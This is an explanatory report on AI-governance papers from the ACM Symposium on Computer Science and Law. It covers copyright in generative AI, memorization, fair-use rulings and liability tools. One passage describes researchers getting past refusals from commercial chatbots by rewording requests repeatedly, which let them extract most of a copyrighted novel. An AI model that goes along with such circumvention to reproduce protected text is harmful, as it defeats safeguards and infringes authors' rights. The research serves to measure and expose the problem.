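# Papers on AI Regulation, Liability and Generative AI at the ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law

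## The symposium and its papers on AI governance

The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law (CSLAW or CS&Law) is an academic conference for research that draws on both fields. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists, sponsors it. The papers cover topics including encryption, privacy, redistricting and software copyright. Many recent ones concern AI governance, meaning the copyright rules, liability rules and regulatory duties that apply to people who build or use AI systems.

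The first symposium met at New York Law School on October 28 and 29, 2019, with Joan Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Yale, as general chair. It published no research papers. Its contents page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *CSLAW 2019* (2019), lists only opening remarks, keynotes and panels. The organizers chose not to publish entries to the student paper competition so that students could still publish them elsewhere, according to the call for submissions, ACM's *CSLaw 2019* (2019). The organizers proposed a regular series in September 2021 and ACM approved it, according to the preface to the next proceedings, published by ACM (2022). The symposium then met in Washington in November 2022, Boston in March 2024, Munich in March 2025 and Berkeley in March 2026. The ACM Symposium on Computer Science and Law site announces a sixth edition in Chicago for March 2027.

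### The intersection rule

Unlike many conferences and journals that take papers on law and technology, CSLAW accepts only papers that belong to both computer science and law. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a paper that puts a field in order), Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025) call this the intersection rule, meaning that the "and" in the symposium's name is a logical "and". The organizers ask for work that combines "rigorous, technical computer-science reasoning with rigorous legal analysis." A new machine-learning technique does not qualify merely because it was tested on court documents, and a legal analysis does not qualify merely because its subject is a technology. Feigenbaum and Weitzner do not object to such papers, but they think machine-learning conferences and law journals already serve them well.

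The rule also allows some work that those other venues might refuse. According to Feigenbaum and Weitzner, a CSLAW paper need not be original enough for a computer-science conference or a law journal. The technical and legal problems may each have a known solution, and the research can be to work out whether those solutions are compatible, which nobody yet knows.

The main example is police access to encrypted data. The legal question looks settled, since an officer with a valid warrant may search a device. But where only the user holds the decryption key, the officer may be entitled to search and still unable to read anything. Many experts think it would be extremely hard to build a system that admits only authorized officers without weakening encryption for everyone or costing too much, though no one has proved it impossible. Australia passed a statute in 2018 that compels companies to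 help with decryption unless doing so would create a systemic vulnerability, a term that now needs a definition both courts and engineers can use.

This example only partly supports the claim about known solutions, because the technical half is unsolved. Another paper on their list, by Bitan, Canetti, Goldwasser and Wexler in the 2022 proceedings, fits better. Police sometimes gather evidence with secret software, and a defendant has a right to challenge that evidence. A zero-knowledge proof, an established cryptographic method, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Bitan and colleagues showed how to attach such proofs to the software so that a defence expert can test it while the code stays hidden. Their contribution was to combine an existing right with an existing method.

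Feigenbaum and Weitzner observe that researchers can approach the intersection of computer science and law from either side. Some start from a law whose technical meaning is unclear. For example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that anonymized data prevent the "singling out" of individuals but does not define the phrase precisely. Cohen and Nissim gave it a mathematical definition. They proved that any release method satisfying differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the published result, meets their standard, but that a method satisfying k-anonymity, under which each record looks the same as at least k−1 others, may fail it. The finding about k-anonymity mattered in practice because an official EU advisory body had told data holders that k-anonymity removed the risk of singling out. Within AI governance, Meding and Sorge's paper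 on the EU definition of a deep fake also starts from the law.

Other researchers start from a technology whose legal status is unclear, as Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann did when they examined how US copyright law applies to generative AI. Some papers fit neither pattern. Feigenbaum and Weitzner put Cooper, Frankle and De Sa's study of non-determinism in this group. A non-deterministic process can give different results from the same inputs.

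Several of the papers Feigenbaum and Weitzner present as exemplary did not appear at CSLAW. Cohen and Nissim published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2020, and Barocas and Selbst's well-known article on discrimination by data mining came out in the *California Law Review* in 2016. Feigenbaum and Weitzner have also both chaired the symposium, so their account of the field is an organizer's statement of what the symposium should publish. They acknowledge that such work has limited influence, noting that the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in 2025 despite warnings like those in Scheffler's article on the privacy dangers of online age checks, one of their examples.

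The 2025 call for papers, as reposted on myhuiban's *CSLAW 2025* page, lists "regulation and liability for artificial intelligence" among its topics and allows the program committee to reject a paper as out of scope. It also lets authors respond to reviewers before the decision, partly because computer scientists and lawyers may judge the same paper by different standards.

### Counting the AI governance papers

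dblp lists 45 items in the three volumes of research papers from 2022 to 2025: 17 in *CSLAW 2022*, 13 in *CSLAW 2024* and 15 in *CSLAW 2025*. Fourteen of them concern the law that applies to AI systems or a way to check whether those systems comply with it.

| Proceedings | All papers | Copyright | Liability | Regulatory tests | Other AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
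| 2024 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Three of the papers are about copyright. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) propose a quantitative way to judge how similar two works are. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) discuss the supply chain behind generative AI, and Yew (2024) discusses copyright liability when developers build on pre-trained models. The 2022 paper is not specifically about AI, but it is included here because courts apply the same similarity test to the output of generative models.

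Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), Judson and six colleagues (2024), and Goodyear (2025) address liability. Judson and colleagues use automated reasoning to question the decisions of systems such as self-driving cars. Goodyear's *Artificial Infringement* would fit equally well among the copyright papers.

The regulatory group has five papers. Two are on collusion between pricing algorithms, by Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) and Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025). Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) ask what makes one algorithm less discriminatory than another, and Meding and Sorge (2025) write about deep fakes. Gillis's *Orthogonalizing Inputs* (2024) examines a method for keeping race or sex from influencing a model's predictions through other variables.

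Three more papers relevant to AI governance fall outside these groups. Henderson, Hu, Diab and Pineau (2024) argue that tests of AI models meant for professional work should reflect the codes of conduct that bind human professionals, as well as the accuracy of answers. Gordon-Tapiero, Ligett and Nissim (2025) treat data as a rival good, one that loses value to others when somebody uses it, whereas economists usually assume data can be reused without loss. Shadmy and Ligett (2024) reconsider decentralized AI, in which no single company holds all the data and computing power.

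The count leaves out two close calls from 2022: Kesari's paper on trade-offs between privacy, fairness and accuracy, and Henderson, Chugg, Anderson and Ho's on government use of algorithms that learn as they make decisions. Including both would bring the total to sixteen. Papers in which AI does legal work are more clearly outside the count. The 2025 volume has three, including Gray, Zhang and Ashley's on generating legal arguments with language models. Judging by their titles, these three look much like the computing-applied-to-law papers that Feigenbaum and Weitzner would direct to other venues, so the committee may read the rule more loosely than Feigenbaum and Weitzner do.

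This report covers only four of the papers from the 2026 symposium in Berkeley. TUM Legal Tech, a research group in Munich, announced two of them, one on predicting court decisions and one on how well language models handle layered legal arguments. Both concern models that do legal reasoning, so neither is counted here as a paper on AI governance. Stanford RegLab lists the other two in the 2026 proceedings. Four papers are too few to show whether the share on AI governance has risen or fallen since the Munich symposium.

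### Technical and legal groundwork

A generative model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, that produces text, images or other content. For a language model, developers collect a great deal of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have been more likely. In symbols, training lowers the loss

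L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, that token adds about 0.69 to the loss; if it gave one in a hundred, about 4.6. Developers usually follow this with further training on chosen examples and human ratings, to make the model useful and to discourage unwanted output.

A user then supplies a prompt. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one, usually with some randomness, and the process repeats with the new token added to the text. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Most of the output appears in no single training document, but some of it does. Memorization is a model's retention of training data in a form that allows some of it to be reproduced. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance*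 (2026) describes a line of technical research on the plainest case, in which models output training text word for word.

Copyright law can apply both when a model is trained and when it produces output. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that in most countries, authors have exclusive rights to reproduce their works, to distribute them and to make derivative works such as translations or sequels. Using one of those rights without permission or a legal exception is infringement. In training, the likely infringing act is copying works into a dataset. For output to infringe under US law, it must be substantially similar to the protected expression in the earlier work. Copyright does not protect ideas, facts or styles, so a model may write a sea story in the style of a living novelist, but reproducing a few pages of that novelist's own sentences could infringe.

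Fair use, the main US exception to copyright, permits some unlicensed uses. Courts decide each case on four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. No formula combines the factors. A court can find that a developer's training was fair but that a particular output infringes, because the two uses differ in purpose, amount taken and market effect.

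The law must also determine who is liable for an infringement. Suppose a subscriber asks an image generator for a picture and receives a near copy of a film company's character. Direct liability falls on whoever made the copy, and it is debatable whether that was the subscriber or the company running the service. Indirect, or secondary, liability is responsibility for someone else's infringement. A company might bear it for encouraging the infringement, for example, or for profiting from it while having the power to stop it. In 2026, the Supreme Court changed the US rules on indirect liability in *Cox v. Sony Music*, unanimously reversing a lower court's ruling against an internet provider over its customers' piracy. The Media Law Resource Center's *Legal Frontiers in Digital Media 2026* (2026) describes the implications for secondary liability as massive. All the CSLAW papers counted above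 came out before that decision.

Outside copyright, the usual choice is between negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, an injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. US judges sometimes say reasonable care requires a precaution if its burden B is less than P × L, the probability of the harm times its size. If a $50,000 safety test would have removed a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10 million accident, the expected harm was $100,000, and skipping the test was negligent. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it took care. Direct copyright infringement in the US works this way, since an innocent copier still infringes. Negligence is harder to apply to AI because a court has to decide what a careful developer could have foreseen from a system whose outputs vary.

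Regulation applies before anyone has been hurt. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) sets out how the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems by risk. The Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and places heavy duties on high-risk systems. Some others have only transparency duties, and the rest count as minimal risk. Most duties fall on either the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, or the deployer, which uses it professionally. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer that buys it is the deployer. Both must comply even if they are outside the EU, provided the tool's results affect people inside it. An employer that puts its own name on a high-risk tool, or substantially modifies it, takes over the provider's duties.

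## Copyright in the training and output of generative AI

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that people must specify which part of generative AI they mean before they can say whether it infringes copyright. One organization may collect the data, another may train a model on it, and others may adapt the model or sell access to it. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann divide this work into eight stages, which they call the generative-AI supply chain. Cooper also included the paper as a chapter in a dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024).

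| Stage | Who acts | What may be copied | Copyright question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Creation of works | Writers, artists, programmers | Earlier works they drew on | Is the work original, and recorded in a stable form? |
| 2. Conversion to data | Publishers, people who scan or upload | The whole work, as a file | Did the copier have permission? |
| 3. Dataset curation | Companies or non-profits | Up to billions of files | Was access lawful, and is the copying fair use? |
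| 4. Pre-training | Model developer | The dataset, and perhaps works into the weights | Is training fair use? Do the weights contain a copy? |
| 5. Fine-tuning | The same developer or another | The base model and new data | Does the new model derive from works inside the old one? |
| 6. Release or deployment | Publisher of the weights, or operator of a service | The weights | Does sharing the model distribute copies? |
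| 7. Generation | User and service | Protected expression in the output | Is the output too similar, and who made it? |
| 8. Alignment | Developer and paid raters | Prompts and outputs kept as feedback | May the developer reuse them, and did it try to prevent copying? |

### One passage in the supply chain

Suppose a novel contains a 200-word description of a lighthouse at dusk. Readers quote the description on several hundred websites, and somebody uploads the whole novel to a shadow library, an online collection of pirated books. A company assembling a dataset could buy the novel and scan it, and it could delete repeated text. Instead, it downloads the novel free from the shadow library and leaves all the quotations in.

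A second company trains a model on the dataset. Each time the passage appears, training makes its words a little more probable, until the model can complete the passage from its opening. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann call this the Snoopy effect, after a cartoon dog so common in training data that image generators draw him readily. The user may not even have to name the character. One of their own Midjourney images of an archaeologist resembled Indiana Jones, though the prompt did not name him. The prompt "ice princess" produced something close to Elsa from *Frozen*, but that resemblance may be lawful because copyright does not protect stock elements such as ice crystals and flowing hair.

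A third company fine-tunes the model to write travel brochures, using only text it owns. Its staff may never have heard of the novel, but the model still contains the passage. A fourth company offers the fine-tuned model through a website and adds a filter that blocks exact matches with known books. A hotel owner asks for a description of a lighthouse at dusk and gets the novelist's description with ten words changed, so the filter misses it.

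A court held George Harrison liable for "My Sweet Lord" even though it accepted that he had copied an earlier song subconsciously, because even an innocent copier infringes. But the direct infringer has to be the party whose action most closely caused the copy, and Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann think which party that is depends on the prompt. The hotel owner asked innocently, so the website looks more like the copier. If the owner had asked for the passage by title, the website would resemble a copy shop whose customer chose what to copy. A court might hold both the user and the service liable if the user asked for a "frozen 3 screenplay" and the service had been trained on thousands of Hollywood scripts. Goodyear's *Artificial Infringement* also deals with who the infringer is.

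After a complaint, the developer can train the model to avoid the passage or improve the filter, but neither step reliably removes the passage from the weights. When the paper came out, removing one work's influence from a model was still an unsolved problem, and retraining from scratch could cost millions of dollars. Deleting the repeated quotations at the third stage would have been far cheaper, but the company that could have done it may never deal with the hotel owner or the novelist.

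The paper sets out four rules that courts might adopt in such a case, without saying who should win. Courts could find no one liable, though the paper argues that this would be unstable, because developers would add generative components to other products to launder copyrighted works. Courts could hold only users liable, for what they generate. They could make services block particular works after receiving notice. They could also treat the model itself as an infringing copy, in which case developers would need licences for their training data.

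### Measuring substantial similarity

Infringement depends first on whether the brochure text is substantially similar to the novel. US courts use several tests for this. Some ask how an ordinary observer would react. Others follow *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a 1992 software case in which the court separated a program into levels of abstraction, filtered out everything copyright does not protect and compared what remained. *Formalizing Human Ingenuity* (Scheffler, Tromer and Varia, 2022) proposes a numerical measure for that comparison.

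Their idea is to ask how much easier it is to produce the later work with the original at hand. The plaintiff writes the shortest program she can that prints the later work y, given the original x. The defendant writes the shortest program that prints y without the protected parts of x. Both programs get agreed background material free, such as facts, public-domain books and the unprotected parts of the two works. A program M that runs for t steps costs

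C(M) = |M| + ⌈log₂ t⌉,

where |M| is its length in bits. The measure, which they call derivation similarity, is

D = C(defendant's program, given the background) − C(plaintiff's program, given the background and x).

The running-time term stops either side from submitting a tiny program that tries every possible text until it reaches the right one. Searching 2ⁿ candidates takes about 2ⁿ steps, which adds about n bits to the total, roughly as many as writing out the text would add.

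The brochure case can be illustrated with invented counts. English takes roughly 12 bits a word, by an estimate cited in the paper, so writing out 200 words from scratch takes about 2,400 bits. With 100 bits of other code and 10 for a running time of about a thousand steps, the defendant's program totals 2,510 bits. The plaintiff's program can point to the right place in the novel (20 bits) and list the ten changed words, at 8 bits for each position and 12 for each new word (200 bits). With the same 110 bits of overhead, it totals 330 bits. The difference, D, is 2,180 bits, close to the maximum of 2,510. If the model had written a fresh description, access to the novel might have reduced the total by only 50 bits.

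However, the result depends heavily on what counts as background. If a judge decides that 120 of the 200 words are stock description that any writer might use, those words add no bits to the defendant's total. The total then falls by 1,440 bits to 1,070, and D drops to 740.

Scheffler and colleagues tested the measure on six decided cases. In *Feist* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a publisher to copy listings from another company's phone book because neither facts nor their alphabetical arrangement is original. With the listings in the background, both programs do almost the same work and D is near zero. In *Kalpakian* (1971), a jeweller could not stop a competitor from selling jewelled bee pins. A bee's shape leaves few ways to place the jewels, and under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect expression when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The measure's results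 also matched the courts' rulings on bookkeeping forms (*Baker*), part numbers (*Southco*), sweepstakes rules (*Morrissey*) and the rewritten software in *Altai*.

The defendant won all six cases, so they don't show whether the measure gives a high score when courts find infringement. The authors also did not write the competing programs or count their bits. In *Altai*, for example, they assumed that the two counts were close because the court had found no protected similarity.

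A court using the measure would still have to choose the background, decide how closely a program must reproduce the later work, and set the number of bits at which similarity becomes substantial. The measure does not address whether the defendant had access to the original or whether the use was fair.

Generative models add a difficulty that the paper does not discuss. If the defendant could include in the background the weights of a model that had memorized the novel, a very short program could print the passage. The paper does warn of a similar trick, in which a party splits the disputed work into two random-looking files and asks for both as background. To exclude the weights for the same reason, a court would have to decide whether they contain the novel.

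### Whether a model's weights are a copy

US law defines a copy as an object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, either directly or with a machine. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a Blu-ray disc is a copy of a film even though nobody can read the disc by eye. On this view, a model that can output the lighthouse passage is itself a copy of it, even if no user ever asks for the passage.

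That argument covers only works the model has memorized. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in the *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, note that people outside the field often stretch the term "memorization" to cover an artist's style, which the technical measurements do not detect. The amount of text researchers can extract from a model is therefore important.

One test for memorization is to give a model the start of a passage and calculate the probability that it continues word for word, which is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.95, it will reproduce all 50 about one time in 13. At 0.3 per token, the chance is less than one in 10²⁶, so a high probability for the whole passage is very unlikely to be luck.

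For *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues gave models 50 tokens from a book and computed the chance that they would produce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. For Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, the figure was 0.13%. Most of the models they tested had not memorized most of the books.

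A model can memorize almost all of one book and almost none of another, which helps to explain an apparently contrary result in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by Kadrey and other authors over Llama. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract training data but could get no more than 50 tokens from the plaintiffs' books, according to *AI and copyright* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Clifford Chance.

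Commercial services add safeguards, so Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested four such services in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026). They supplied the opening of a book, asked for a continuation and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, and Grok 3 produced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers tried many altered versions of the request until one worked. Claude then produced 95.8%, and GPT-4.1 produced 4% before refusing to continue. Few ordinary users would go to such lengths, but the researchers showed that the text was recoverable despite the safeguards.

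Courts disagree about the legal consequences. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the English High Court found that the image model Stable Diffusion did not store its training data, and so was not an "infringing copy" that Stability could be liable for bringing into the UK. Clifford Chance notes that the judge had no evidence that the model had memorized any particular work. Getty had also dropped its claims about outputs. Research cited by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann shows that Stable Diffusion did memorize some photographs, so a claimant with stronger extraction evidence might do better.

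In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by a German music-rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics were contained in OpenAI's models because the models could reproduce them almost verbatim, much as a compressed file contains a song with some detail lost.

On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against the music generator Suno over six songs. It found that the training, the memorization, the offering of the model and the outputs all infringed copyright, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Because Suno had trained in the United States, the German judges applied the American fair-use test, which they explained over 30 pages. Suno must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026). Both Munich decisions are first-instance rulings that higher courts could reverse.

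German law is more lenient toward people who only compile data. In 2024 a Hamburg court held that LAION, a non-profit that assembled a widely used image dataset, could rely on an exception for scientific research even if companies later used the dataset commercially.

No US court has directly decided whether a model's weights are copies of the works it was trained on. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that the model held compressed copies of the authors' books, but he noted that filters stopped users from receiving them and that the authors had not alleged infringing outputs. *Position* (2026), a preprint on liability for training, argues that suppressing outputs later cannot cure any infringement in training, because that infringement is complete once the copying has happened.

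### Fair use and the Anthropic settlement

*Bartz* and *Kadrey*, both decided by trial judges in June 2025, are the main US rulings on training generative models. Both judges found training highly transformative, meaning it used the books for a very different purpose, and ruled that it was fair use. They disagreed about harm to the market. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which copyright does not forbid even if the children grow up to write competing books. Judge Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey*, called the analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He thought evidence of a market flooded in this way could defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had offered none.

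In the one appellate decision, on September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence and for Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters. Ross had used material derived from Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to build a legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on AI training and fair use. In the opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which Ross used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Westlaw.

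Commentators dispute how far the decision reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks it threatens other developers. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine. The measure proposed by Scheffler and colleagues illustrates this objection, because a headnote that closely follows the judge's words would add very few bits when the judicial opinion is in the background. But the trial judge stressed that Ross's tool did not generate new text, so a chatbot developer can still argue that its use is different.

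Anthropic settled *Bartz* for at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. Feigenbaum and Weitzner take the settlement as evidence that "the generative-AI industry and the courts accept" that creators deserve compensation when developers train on their work.

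Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought. He did not excuse downloading pirated books to build a permanent library. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes his statement that buying a copy later "will not absolve it of liability for the theft". The payment therefore settled a claim about piracy rather than training. If Anthropic had bought and scanned every book, it would have owed the authors nothing more under this ruling. Chhabria also rejected the idea that authors are entitled to a market in training licences. The Third Circuit's decision supports the case for compensation better than the settlement does, at least where the developer competes with the work it copied.

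### When one company trains and another adapts

In *Break It 'Til You Make It*, Yew (2024) points out that legal tests for AI training tend to be based on the assumption that one developer both trains a model and deploys it, and that their results depend largely on what the finished system does. Companies that build general models for others to adapt do not fit this assumption. Yew examines past cases on indirect liability to see how these companies might limit their legal risk.

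An earlier workshop paper, Yew and Hadfield-Menell's *Break It Till You Make It* (2023), gives an example. Company A, with no particular product in mind, trains a general model on a large music collection that includes Ariana Grande's songs. The model produces only numerical representations of music. Company B adapts it to complete melodies, using public-domain examples, and the finished system writes a tune very like "Thank U, Next". Company B can say that it never used Grande's songs. Only Company A's stage used her recordings, but that stage is also the easiest to defend, because the company can say that it only analysed music.

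The supply-chain account covers part of this. Company A reproduced the recordings when it copied them into a dataset, so it needs a separate fair-use defence for that copying, whatever happens later. If the song can be recovered from the weights, and weights can be copies, then Company A gave Company B a copy, and Company B copied it again. Company B's ignorance would not protect it from direct liability, just as George Harrison was held liable for infringement even though he had copied a song subconsciously.

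Yew's argument is stronger when nobody can recover the song from the general model. Company A then relies on fair use, and the US rulings so far favour its position. Clifford Chance infers from *Kadrey* that courts are more likely to find training transformative when a model serves many purposes. Ross, which built a narrow tool to compete with its source, lost. A developer that trains a general model and leaves the competing product to its customers resembles Meta more than Ross. None of these rulings decided whether a company that adapts someone else's model is liable, though Chhabria suggested that future plaintiffs bring evidence about downstream uses.

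Yew and Hadfield-Menell propose closing the gap with a duty of care. Developers of general models would have to monitor their training and evaluate how others use the models, and courts could consider this when they decide fair use or indirect liability. The European Union has moved partly in this direction. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models applies whether a developer builds the model into its own product or supplies it to another company. But none of the policy documents the paper reviews contains an enforcement mechanism that reaches companies in Company B's position. A UK government assessment also warns that small firms have fewer resources to check whether the models they use comply.

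## Liability for what an AI system does

In many disputes outside copyright, the injured person has to prove fault. With ordinary software, that can mean finding the bad rule in the code. Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, explain why machine learning code may contain no such rule. An engineer writes a procedure for training models, and running it twice can produce two models that treat the same person differently.

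### One procedure, many possible models

Some of this variation is stochastic, meaning that probability theory describes it. For example, training software may draw a random sample of the data. An engineer can repeat the same draws by fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, but other differences remain. PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, selects fast calculation methods while running, and these selections can change the resulting model. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but it can be much slower.

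Once trained, a credit-scoring model gives the same applicant the same score every time. Cooper and colleagues think legal writers have focused too much on the finished model and its error rate. They recommend looking at the whole distribution of models that the training procedure could have produced. In their example, some of these models give two people different credit scores, while others give them the same score. There is no true credit score that could show which models are right.

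Suppose a lender trains models A and B with the same code and tests both on 1,000 past borrowers. Each is wrong about 100 of them. They share 60 of those errors, and each makes 40 that the other does not, so the models are equally accurate but disagree about 80 people. The lender keeps B, which rejects a new applicant, Dana, whom A would have approved.

Dana cannot prove fault by showing that B is less accurate than A, and she cannot blame the code, because the same code produced A. The lender can add that a careful competitor might also have ended up with B. Dana would have better evidence if an expert retrained the model 100 times. If 97 of those models approve her, her refusal was due to chance in one training run, and the lender could have caught it by training a few models and comparing them. Skipping that check looks negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm to applicants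 like her. If only 52 approve her, the training procedure does not give a reliable result in her case, and her better argument is that a person should have decided. Retraining 100 times is practical for a small credit model but hardly for a large language model.

The variation can also matter for discrimination law. Cooper and colleagues cite experiments by Qian and others, who trained models repeatedly with the same data, procedure and seed. Fairness measures varied by up to 12.6%, and in some cases one model met a US compliance threshold that another failed.

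The paper's broader criticism is of the phrase "code is law", which the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig made famous. It means that software regulates people much as law does. For example, a website that requires a password enforces a rule, and a government can change that rule by regulating the software. Cooper and colleagues object that this assumes code made of fixed if/then instructions. Machine learning needs some randomness to work at all. Judges can also decide similar cases differently, but they have to give reasons and answer for their decisions, and the legal system treats arbitrary results as mistakes to correct.

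Their objection is stronger for training code than for a model already in use. Model B will reject Dana's application every time she applies with the same details, so its effect on her is much like that of a written rule, although nobody wrote one. A legislature that wants to control the outcome would have to test the model as well as inspect the training code.

### Putting the car on the stand

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in the symposium's 2024 proceedings, presents a tool called soid for examining the particular program involved in an accident. An investigator can use it to find out what the program did and what it would have done in other circumstances, much as a lawyer might cross-examine a driver.

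Suppose a car is programmed to enter a junction if the other car is signalling right or is more than 20 metres away, and otherwise to wait. Just before a crash, the other car was signalling right from 15 metres away. The investigator takes these facts from the first car's logs and writes them as the equations s = right and d = 15.

Next, soid runs the program with s and d left as unknowns, a technique called symbolic execution. Wherever the program could branch, soid follows each possible branch and records the conditions that lead there. The result is a formula for the program's logic:

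Π = (s = right ∧ move) ∨ (s ≠ right ∧ d > 20 ∧ move) ∨ (s ≠ right ∧ d ≤ 20 ∧ wait),

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The investigator then chooses a scenario φ and a behaviour β to ask about. A factual query checks what happened: with s = right and d = 15, did the car move? A counterfactual query changes the facts. To see whether the signal mattered, the investigator keeps d = 15 and allows any signal. The actual facts, F, are excluded so that the real event cannot answer a hypothetical question. Judson and colleagues separate two kinds of counterfactual:

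- Would the car necessarily have done β? This is true if (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β holds for every possible value.
- Might the car have done β? This is true if φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β holds for at least one.

A program called an SMT solver either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Here, it would report that the car might have waited, and give "signal = straight" as an example. The investigator adds that to the established facts and decides what to ask next. If the solver proves that no values work, that rules out every case in the chosen range, whereas a test drive covers only one case at a time.

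For their demonstration, Judson and colleagues simulated a crash in which a self-driving car entered a junction without the right of way, and the other car signalled right but went straight on. They trained three versions of the self-driving car with different rewards, and all three moved into the junction. The researchers could not tell from the logs alone whether the crash was a reasonable mistake, reckless, or deliberate, such as one staged for insurance money, but they could tell by using counterfactual queries.

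| Car | Rewarded in training for | Might it have waited if the signal were different? | Might it have waited if the other car's position could differ too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashes | Yes | Yes |
| Impatient | Speed only | No | No |
| Pathological | Crashes, and slightly for speed | No | Yes |

The impatient car would have moved in every case the investigator allowed. The pathological car ignored the signal but sometimes waited when the other car was elsewhere. This is consistent with waiting for a chance to crash but doesn't prove it, because a single case of waiting could have other explanations. Judson and colleagues also knew how they had trained each car, while an investigator of a real crash would have to think of the right questions without already having three explanations to choose between.

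Queries about the signal took about eight seconds. Letting the other car's position vary over a continuous range raised the number of paths through the program from 3 to 19 and the query time to between two and five minutes. Adding a third car that was irrelevant to the decision roughly doubled the time but added no paths. These were small models in a toy driving simulator, so queries about a commercial car's software could take far longer.

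Because soid analyses the whole program, it can also find faults outside the model. In a second example, a program calculated body mass index from pounds and inches using the formula for kilograms and metres, so someone 70 inches tall would have to weigh 147,000 pounds to reach an index of 30. The program passed the incorrect index to a sound model, which classed the patient as low risk. An expert who examined only the model would find nothing wrong, and might clear the firm that wrote the program.

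To use soid, an investigator needs the program's code and logs, and has to trust that both match what ran on the road. By contrast, Hartline, Long and Zhang's audit for price collusion works from sales data. The published version of soid handles only deterministic programs and does not support deep neural networks, on which many current AI systems rely. It can determine whether the car would have decided to brake. A negligence claim also requires showing that braking would have prevented the crash, which soid cannot determine because it does not model the car's surroundings.

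Judson and colleagues ask whether a car's behaviour is consistent with a purpose, without claiming that the car has intentions. They suggest holding the company or person who controls the car responsible, roughly as an employer is responsible for an employee's actions.

### Making the AI the infringer

Goodyear's *Artificial Infringement*, from the 2025 proceedings, proposes a different arrangement for copyright. Goodyear had outlined the argument for general readers in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, an essay in the Fall 2024 issue of *Issues in Science and Technology*. In the essay's example, a student named Shane asks the chatbot Claude for a love song, sets the lyrics to music and posts a recording online. He doesn't realize that the words resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story", and he could owe tens of thousands of dollars as a result.

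Goodyear argues against making either the user or the developer automatically liable for every infringing output. He applies the test of who most closely caused the copy, which US courts call volition. When people used a remote service to record television programmes, courts treated the viewer who chose the programme as the copier. Shane did not choose Swift's words, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, did not want Claude to produce them. Goodyear would still hold users liable if they deliberately got round the safeguards, and developers liable if their systems were almost certain to infringe, but he thinks most cases are like Shane's. He adds that automatic liability could drive out small developers without preventing much infringement, because developers cannot fully control what their models produce.

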